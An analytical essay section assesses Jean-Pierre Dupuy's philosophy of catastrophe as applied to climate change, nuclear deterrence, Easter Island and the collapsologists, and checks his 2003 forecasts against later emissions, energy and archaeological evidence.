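In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. In 2003, Dupuy called these targets derisory. He wrote that the world would have to halve its emissions to stop carbon dioxide from building up in the atmosphere, and he expected them to keep rising until at least 2030. In his view, developing countries would have to be kept from following the rich countries' model of growth, and the rich countries could not ask this of them without giving up the model themselves.

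Dupuy thought the United States at least played fair, since it openly refused to give up its way of life. He considered European governments hypocrites because they promised to respect the Kyoto Protocol but took care not to tell their voters that it was a tiny first step, or how much the next steps would disrupt their lives.

Dupuy was right about Kyoto, and if anything he asked for too little. Oceans and plants absorb about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit, so halving emissions would stop the build-up in the atmosphere for a while, but net emissions have to fall to about zero to stop the warming. His forecast has held so far. Apart from short dips, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose from about 28 billion tonnes in 2003 to about 38 billion in 2025. French voters also reacted to the cost much as he would have expected. In 2018 the yellow-vest protests against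 fuel taxes led the government to freeze its carbon tax.

The European record fits less well with his belief that rich countries must give up growth. Between 1990 and 2024, the European Union cut its emissions by more than a third while its economy grew by about 70 per cent. Some of the early fall in emissions came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former communist countries, and the cuts are still too slow.

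Economists who favour a price on carbon start from the same burden on the public and propose to share it better. Interviewed by Delafosse and Vendryes (2022) in *La taxe carbone entre croissance verte et sobriété*, the economist Christian Gollier argues that a universal carbon price could make the transition both fair and efficient. The record of climate policy gives this some support. According to La Vie des idées (2026), the economist Fanny Henriet cites a 2024 assessment of 1,500 climate measures in 41 countries, which found that only 63 had really worked. In each successful case, governments had combined the measure with others, including taxes, subsidies or an end to support for fossil fuels. The researchers looked for large, abrupt falls in emissions, so the low success rate of 4 per cent would leave out measures that work slowly.

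### Capitalism and the end of the world

After the 2008 financial crisis, Dupuy gave another reason why governments cling to growth. He wrote that capitalism can exist only if the people who run it believe it is immortal. Full employment today requires firms to expect expansion to continue into the distant future, and in his view this is how growth became sacred.

Dupuy explains the point with a puzzle about a condemned man. The man learns on a Sunday that he will hang during the coming week, on a day that will surprise him. He reasons that it cannot be the following Sunday, because by Saturday afternoon he would know. He then rules out Saturday for the same reason, then Friday, and so on through every day. When the hangman comes on Thursday, the man is surprised. His reasoning depends on a known last day, and Dupuy observes that capitalism has none, so nobody reasons backwards from its end.

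But people can be unsure when something will end without believing that it will last for ever. To an investor who wants a 5 per cent return, a share that pays 5 dollars a year for ever is worth 100 dollars. If the investor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance each year that everything will collapse, the share is still worth a little over 80 dollars, so investors can know that capitalism will end one day and still invest.

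In 2022 Dupuy borrowed an argument, which he called very conjectural, from Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was an early investor in Facebook. In the example, an investor gives business as a whole a 10 per cent chance of surviving, and a certain share will be worth 100 dollars if it does. The obvious value of the share today is 10 per cent of 100 dollars, or 10 dollars, and even that leaves out the infinite loss in the other 90 per cent of cases. Thiel claims that investors in recent bubbles paid close to 100 dollars because they refused to think about the catastrophe and considered only the futures in which they survived, in all of which the share was worth 100 dollars. Dupuy compares this to a lottery advertisement boasting that 100 per cent of winners bought a ticket. He concludes that a hidden fear of the apocalypse drives markets to extreme optimism.

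The arithmetic does not support that conclusion. If nothing matters after the collapse, money doesn't either. Ten dollars in the bank is worth 10 dollars if business survives and nothing if it does not, while the share is worth 100 dollars if business survives and nothing otherwise. Leaving interest aside, the share is therefore better than cash at any price below 100 dollars. An investor who dreads the end of the world and one who has never thought about it should both be willing to pay 100 dollars, so a high price is not a sign of hidden dread. Someone who expected the end would have more reason to spend the money now than to buy shares.

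The end of the internet bubble, one of Thiel's cases, also counts against the theory. Capitalism survived, but the Nasdaq index, which included many internet companies, fell by nearly 80 per cent between 2000 and 2002. Investors had overestimated what the shares would be worth if capitalism survived.

### The energy forecasts of 2003

In 2003, Dupuy reviewed the sources of energy to answer technological optimists, who advise patience because they expect engineers to find a solution. He expected no help from new fossil reserves. Nuclear power would have too little fuel to play more than a marginal role, unless engineers used breeder reactors or extracted uranium from the sea. Renewables would be "cruelly" insufficient, partly because they are so dispersed. Coal was abundant, but the world would have to resist the temptation to use it. He added that no specialist body had a realistic scenario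 for getting past the 2040s. Nanotechnology might one day capture the sun's energy, but it would create risks that its own engineers called "phenomenal".

The forecast that fossil fuels would run short was wrong, and their continued abundance has been the problem for the climate. The shale boom helped raise American crude oil production from less than 6 million barrels a day in 2003 to more than 13 million in 2025. Oil companies also found giant fields off Brazil from 2006 and off Guyana from 2015.

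He was also wrong about renewables, at least for electricity. Wind and solar power supplied less than 1 per cent of the world's electricity in 2003. In the first half of 2025, according to the energy think tank Ember, they supplied about 18 per cent, and their output grew by more than demand did. Renewables as a whole, including hydropower, generated more electricity than coal. This growth did not require a revolution in nanotechnology. Most new solar panels use crystalline silicon, a technology already decades old in 2003, and manufacturers, mainly in China, made them very cheap.

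The warning about coal was sound. The world used about 5 billion tonnes of it in 2003 and nearly 9 billion in 2025, and fossil fuels still provide about four fifths of all energy. Dupuy underestimated what engineers could do, but the world has so far mostly added new sources of energy to the old ones.

### Cuts, geoengineering and adaptation

By 2022 Dupuy saw three possible responses to climate change. He wrote that many experts think keeping warming below 2 °C requires a profound change in how people produce, consume and live, and that some say it means leaving capitalism. He found it hard to imagine such a revolution happening in the few decades available. He thinks geoengineering, which means removing carbon dioxide from the air or reducing sunlight on a large scale, continues the arrogance that caused the problem. He calls it homeopathy in large doses, because it treats the disease with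 more of the disease. He considers the third response, adaptation, the most likely and the bleakest.

Dupuy is probably right that emissions cuts will come too late to limit warming to 2 °C. In 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to 2.8 °C of warming this century. But the ranking treats three things that governments can do together as alternatives, and the amount of warming people will have to adapt to depends on how far governments cut emissions. Even without a cultural revolution, the difference between 2 and 3 °C of warming is large.

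His criticism of geoengineering also fits reflecting sunlight much better than removing carbon dioxide. Reflecting sunlight would mask the warming while the carbon dioxide remained, and if people stopped, the hidden warming would return quickly. Removing carbon dioxide takes back some of what people put into the air, so it reduces human interference with the climate instead of adding to it. Large removal schemes can still fail or give governments an excuse to delay.

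Dupuy fears that adaptation will succeed. He borrows the phrase "slow-motion disaster" from scientists he heard discussing thawing permafrost on American radio. He writes that perhaps we should fear a great catastrophe less than a long worsening of present troubles, which people would get through because they can adjust to almost any misery. Such a decline could still end in a sudden collapse.

### Easter Island

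Dupuy uses the example of Easter Island, beginning with the story as the American writer Jared Diamond told it in *Collapse*. A small group of Polynesians landed around the year 1200 on an island with millions of tall trees. They cut and burned the forest to make fields, and their numbers grew until the island was overpopulated and had no trees left. Their society collapsed in the sixteenth century, long before Europeans arrived and destroyed what remained of it. Diamond called this "ecocide".

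Dupuy then turns to the archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, who blame rats for the loss of the island's palms. The rats came in the settlers' canoes, found no predators, and multiplied by feeding on the palms. Without trees, the islanders could not build canoes to fish in the open sea, but they did not starve, since they could eat the rats. Hunt and Lipo consider this a success, but Dupuy finds it horrible and asks, "Is that how we want to live?" In his telling, families and clans survived, but the society disappeared along with its gods, and nobody carved the great statues any more.

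Recent evidence goes against both the collapse and Dupuy's gloomy version of survival. In 2020 Robert DiNapoli and colleagues, including Hunt and Lipo, analysed radiocarbon dates and concluded that the islanders went on building statue platforms after the first Europeans arrived in 1722. In 2024 Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to map the stone-covered gardens where the islanders grew food. The gardens covered far less ground than earlier estimates had suggested and could have fed perhaps 3,000 people, so the huge population that supposedly crashed probably never existed.

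Ancient DNA supports the same conclusion. Also in 2024, Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues published the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. A severe population crash in the seventeenth century would have left a mark in their genes, but the researchers found none. The population appears to have grown slowly from the first settlement until the 1860s.

Layers of burnt palm suggest that people caused part of the forest's loss, whatever part rats played. But the islanders seem to have kept their society going for generations without the forest, so they are a poor example of adaptation leading to slow ruin. Slave raids and smallpox destroyed most of the population in the 1860s. Raiders from Peru carried off about 1,500 people, and the few who returned brought the disease.

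## Does reasoning built for nuclear war fit climate change?

Dupuy drew on the theory of nuclear deterrence for his model of a disaster that is fated but that people can still put off. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough weapons to destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Strategists called this mutually assured destruction, or MAD. It required both countries to leave their own people exposed, because a country that could shield itself might be tempted to attack, and its rival, fearing this, might strike first. Dupuy illustrates the logic with Bill Clinton's visit to Moscow in June 2000. In his paraphrase, Clinton reassured Vladimir Putin that Russia could still annihilate the United States despite the planned American missile shield, even if the Americans had attacked first.

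### Annihilation as a fate

Critics of mutually assured destruction argued that its threat of retaliation is not credible. Suppose a first strike has destroyed part of a country. Retaliating will not bring back the dead and may end human history, so a rational leader would hold back. An enemy who understands this has nothing to fear. Some defenders answered that a country threatens retaliation so that it never has to retaliate. But the threat only frightens an enemy who believes the country would carry it out, and a country that would carry it out intends to kill millions of civilians if attacked.

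Dupuy also argues that a perfect deterrent is self-refuting. Unlike criminal law, nuclear deterrence must not fail even once, but without a failure the enemy never gets proof that the threat is real. His conclusion seems too strong, since people can learn what a weapon does before anyone carries out a particular threat, as they did from Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945.

Some theorists later decided that deterrence needs no threat. In *Mad Made World*, an essay for the journal Inference, Dupuy quotes the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who held that the ability to retaliate is enough, whatever a nation intends or announces. The philosopher David Lewis made the same point by saying "You don't tangle with tigers," since people avoid tigers without asking whether their threats are credible. The strategist Bernard Brodie added that deterrence works well partly because of a "lurking fear" that it might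 fail. The theory became known as existential deterrence because the mere existence of the two arsenals deters both sides.

In Dupuy's interpretation, existential deterrence turns annihilation into a fate that threatens both sides, like an earthquake, without anyone wishing it. If leaders do not tempt fate, they may avoid annihilation for a very long time, though not forever. This removes the credibility problem because deterrence requires only that a war, once begun, could get out of control. Nobody has to believe that a leader would calmly choose to retaliate. In *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Dupuy (2021) concludes that only this theory can "somewhat safeguard" the rationality of deterrence.

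In *The War That Must Not Occur*, his book on nuclear war, Dupuy repeats that a merely possible disaster gives people too little motive to act, because "its non-occurrence is equally possible". But two outcomes can both be possible without being equally likely. John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. He evidently thought that war might not come, but he was still careful.

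### Near misses

Dupuy says that the world came very close to nuclear war several dozen times during the Cold War. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, concluded that deterrence had not worked. "We lucked out," he says in the documentary *The Fog of War*. Dupuy thinks this conclusion may be too hasty. He counts the near misses both for and against deterrence, because he thinks they also protected people by keeping them from growing used to the danger or believing that they would always escape the worst.

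Dupuy explains the idea with an experience of his own. His daughter flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with Air France the day before the same daily flight disappeared into the ocean, and he writes that the near miss still shakes him. He asks whether he would have felt the same if she had flown a year earlier, though she would have landed just as safely. In a near miss, people can still see the catastrophe that did not happen.

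The missile crisis supports Dupuy, since in 1963 the two governments set up a direct line between Moscow and Washington and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But a near miss can only frighten people who know about it. In the same documentary, McNamara says he learned only in 1992 that Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba during the crisis. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s, so it cannot have kept them alert during the Cold War.

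The absence of nuclear war doesn't prove Dupuy's reading either. If there were thirty near misses, each with a 2 per cent chance of ending in war, the chance of getting through all thirty would be about 55 per cent, even if nobody learned anything from them. To support Dupuy's reading, one would have to show that leaders generally took fewer risks after a scare, as they seem to have done after the Cuban missile crisis.

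Dupuy himself gives some evidence against deterrence. A country with a few warheads aimed at cities can inflict unacceptable losses on any enemy, so both sides should have been able to stop at a few. Instead, the world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

Dupuy's rule is to stay neither too close to the abyss nor too far from it, because people at a distance forget the danger. Inference (2018) published a letter objecting that his position, like that of the nuclear strategists, leaves humanity in danger forever. Dupuy does mention an alternative, that everyone renounce violence completely. He offers his rule as the option left if people refuse.

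### How climate change differs

Dupuy included global warming among the dangers for which he devised his method. Gillouard thinks the method suits sudden catastrophes that an accident or error might set off, but not warming, which results from the countless activities that keep an industrial society running, so there is no single mistake to put off. The "accident" in Dupuy's formula also loses its meaning. He wants the catastrophe to keep the smallest possible place in the future, but the planet has already warmed by about 1.4 °C and each further tenth of a degree does more harm, so the only open question is how bad it will get.

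Paralysing fear can also have opposite effects in the two cases. It can stop leaders from launching nuclear weapons, which is all they need to do to avoid a nuclear war. But to limit warming, people have to replace power stations, boilers and cars, and if fear paralyses them, they will keep burning fuel in the old ones.

In a nuclear crisis, a handful of people decide whether to launch, and they and their families could be among the first to die. With climate change, billions of people affect how much carbon dioxide the world emits, and much of the harm will fall on people in other countries and later generations. There are fewer decision-makers if one counts governments, since China, the United States, India and the European Union together produce about 60 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. But no rival is ready to retaliate against a government that emits too much, and most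 of the damage from its emissions falls outside its borders.

Climate change also produces few near misses. Heatwaves and floods cause actual harm, and Dupuy expects warming to make such extremes more frequent. They remind people of the danger but may not lead to prevention. About 15,000 people died in France in the heatwave of August 2003, and the government introduced a heatwave plan the next year. In another heatwave in July 2006, about 4,400 fewer people died than researchers would have expected from the temperatures. The French had learned to protect themselves from heat, but that does not stop the planet from warming.

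The closest thing to an environmental near miss involves the ozone layer. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that industry might have used bromine instead of chlorine in the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively, and Crutzen thought it would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to respond. Like McNamara, he attributed the escape to luck. Governments agreed to limit the chlorine compounds in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, so a fright can lead to prevention. But manufacturers were able to develop substitutes, and most people did not have to change how they lived.

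Gillouard would drop the idea that the catastrophe lies ahead, because it is already harming people and other living things. He thinks fear for those being harmed now motivates people more reliably than fear for unborn descendants, provided the people who feel it already accept a duty to act. Dupuy later described a slow-motion disaster, which is close to Gillouard's view, but a formula for averting a future event does not help with harm that has already begun.

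Other parts of the method do carry over to climate change. Some climate dangers resemble nuclear war more closely, such as the collapse of an ice sheet past a threshold that nobody can locate. For such dangers, it makes sense to speak of postponing disaster through constant vigilance, and each year of delay is valuable. People can also imagine looking back on a disaster, or study how forecasts change behaviour, without an enemy or arsenal.

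Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet would make climate change even more like nuclear war. A few governments could run the scheme, and people would have to keep watch for as long as it lasted because stopping it suddenly would be unsafe. But the idea that some of the danger must remain makes little sense for emissions, because nobody needs to keep burning coal as a reminder of the threat.

### Nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI

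In 2003 Dupuy wrote that nanotechnology might ease the energy problem while creating large new risks. In 2022 he said something similar about nanobiotechnology, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Transhumanists hope that these technologies will free humanity from its present condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Dupuy treats as their leading thinker, devised the concept of existential risk, which in Dupuy's summary covers both extinction and a failure to reach a posthuman future. Pursuing that future also carries the greatest risk of extinction. Dupuy compares the goal to the calm eye of a cyclone, surrounded by winds that grow more violent as one approaches.

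Dupuy reports that Bostrom puts the chance of an apocalypse this century at 20 per cent and that the astronomer Martin Rees puts it at 50 per cent. Rees was giving the odds that present civilisation will not survive the century, which need not mean extinction.

These technologies fit the nuclear pattern better than warming does in one respect, because a single laboratory mistake could release an engineered organism. But someone who accepts the transhumanist view sees a catastrophe both in developing the technologies and in giving them up, so a prophecy of doom can't help that person choose between the two.

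### The dispute with the collapsologists

Dupuy disagrees with the collapsologists about how to announce a disaster. Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens launched the movement in 2015 with *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("how everything can collapse"). Yves Cochet, a former French environment minister, followed in 2019 with *Devant l'effondrement* ("facing collapse"). Dupuy thinks their cause is just, but accuses them of confusing the certain with the necessary. A fact is certain when people know it for sure, and necessary when it could not have been otherwise. A woman may be certain that she drank tea this morning, although she could have had coffee. The product of two long numbers is necessary, but nobody is certain of it before working it out.

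Dupuy wants people to regard the catastrophe as necessary but not certain, so that they still have a reason to act. He quotes the collapsologist Cochet as writing that the collapse of globalised society is "certain" around 2030, and that people can now change its course only marginally. Dupuy thinks the collapsologists influence public opinion but do not understand how to use that influence, and so add to the panic. In his view, they discourage people from acting, as do complacent optimists who trust that humanity always finds a way out. Both groups therefore make a catastrophe more likely, which helps the collapsologists' prediction come true and the optimists' prediction fail. He prefers Jaspers's advice to keep the danger constantly in mind while doing everything possible to prevent it.

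The quotation makes Cochet sound a little surer than he was. In the full sentence, which Gillouard gives, he presents the forecast as a hypothesis and calls collapse possible from 2020, probable in 2025 and certain around 2030. Still, he gave dates, and 2025 passed without a collapse. The charge fits Servigne and Stevens less well. They also call collapse certain, but they add that saying so makes it possible to avoid catastrophic consequences, which is close to what Dupuy wants from a prophecy of doom.

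In *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, Declerck and Macraigne (2025) argue that Dupuy's dispute with Servigne and Stevens is largely unfounded. They trace it to a misunderstanding, both in how Servigne and Stevens took up Dupuy's ideas and in how he rejected theirs. As an alternative, they draw on Gaston Berger, the founder of the French school of foresight studies, who distinguished an event from a situation.

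Cochet describes collapse as an event with a rough date, while Servigne and Stevens define it as a process that ends with most people unable to get basics such as water, food, housing and energy at a reasonable cost through services regulated by law. If collapse is a process, people can ask how far it will go, and for whom, without first settling whether it is certain or necessary.

Whether certainty of catastrophe discourages people from acting is partly a question of fact. Gillouard offers the philosopher Simone Weil as a counterexample. In 1934 she expected modern society to collapse, yet she went on working against oppression until she died. Survey evidence supports Dupuy more. In 2019 Adam Mayer and Keith Smith found that people who thought climate change unstoppable were less willing to change their behaviour or pay to limit it, though some people may call a problem unstoppable because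 they do not want to pay. Gillouard thinks the collapsologists do move people to act, but mostly to prepare themselves and those close to them, which abandons anyone who lacks the means.

### Interests and power

Dupuy holds that people coordinate their actions when they share an image of the future. In *Diabolical Diagramming*, Shores objects that some people profit from continued fossil fuel use and may hope to buy shelter from its effects. Shores retells a story by the writer Douglas Rushkoff, whom five wealthy men had asked to speak about the future of technology. One was building a bunker, and the group spent an hour discussing how to keep control of their guards once money became worthless.

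This is a problem for Dupuy's diagnosis as well as his remedy. The men in the story took the catastrophe seriously, so they planned their escape. Oil companies also had good forecasts. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues compared the warming projections that ExxonMobil's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures, and found that 63 to 83 per cent of the projections were accurate. During much of that time, the company publicly stressed how uncertain climate science was.

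Nuclear deterrence avoids this difficulty. American and Soviet leaders disagreed about almost everything, but both would have lost a nuclear war, so they did not need to have the same plans. Gillouard complains that Dupuy's approach puts everyone "in the same boat" and hides that some people gain from the damage. Drawing on the philosopher and psychoanalyst Pierre-Henri Castel, he argues that naming those people gives others a further motive to act by adding anger to their fear and guilt.

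The objection is weaker if Dupuy does not need everyone to agree. Shores reads him as requiring this, but a carbon tax or a ban on new coal plants binds even companies that never accepted the reasons for it. A majority that shared the image could impose such rules, though it would first have to defeat opponents with money and influence, and projected time does not include a way to do this. Shores suggests aiming disruption at fossil-fuel interests and mentions the campaign group Extinction Rebellion's instructions for blocking roads, but gives no evidence that small disruptions would spread far enough.

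The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas (2008) had already raised related doubts in *De l'incrédulité à l'action*. As Shores reports, Pelopidas warned that people who see how hard the method is to apply may do nothing and hope for luck. He also noted that people may not fear a catastrophe enough until they have lived through a severe one, which is what they want to avoid. Devastating floods and heatwaves now give people some of that experience.

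Dupuy concedes that enlightened doomsaying is "not a blueprint for political action". A philosopher can reasonably leave the blueprint to others, but Dupuy also wants people to judge a metaphysics by its usefulness. If the main obstacle to climate action is a powerful industry that already knows what is coming, a better way of believing in the future will help only the industry's opponents.
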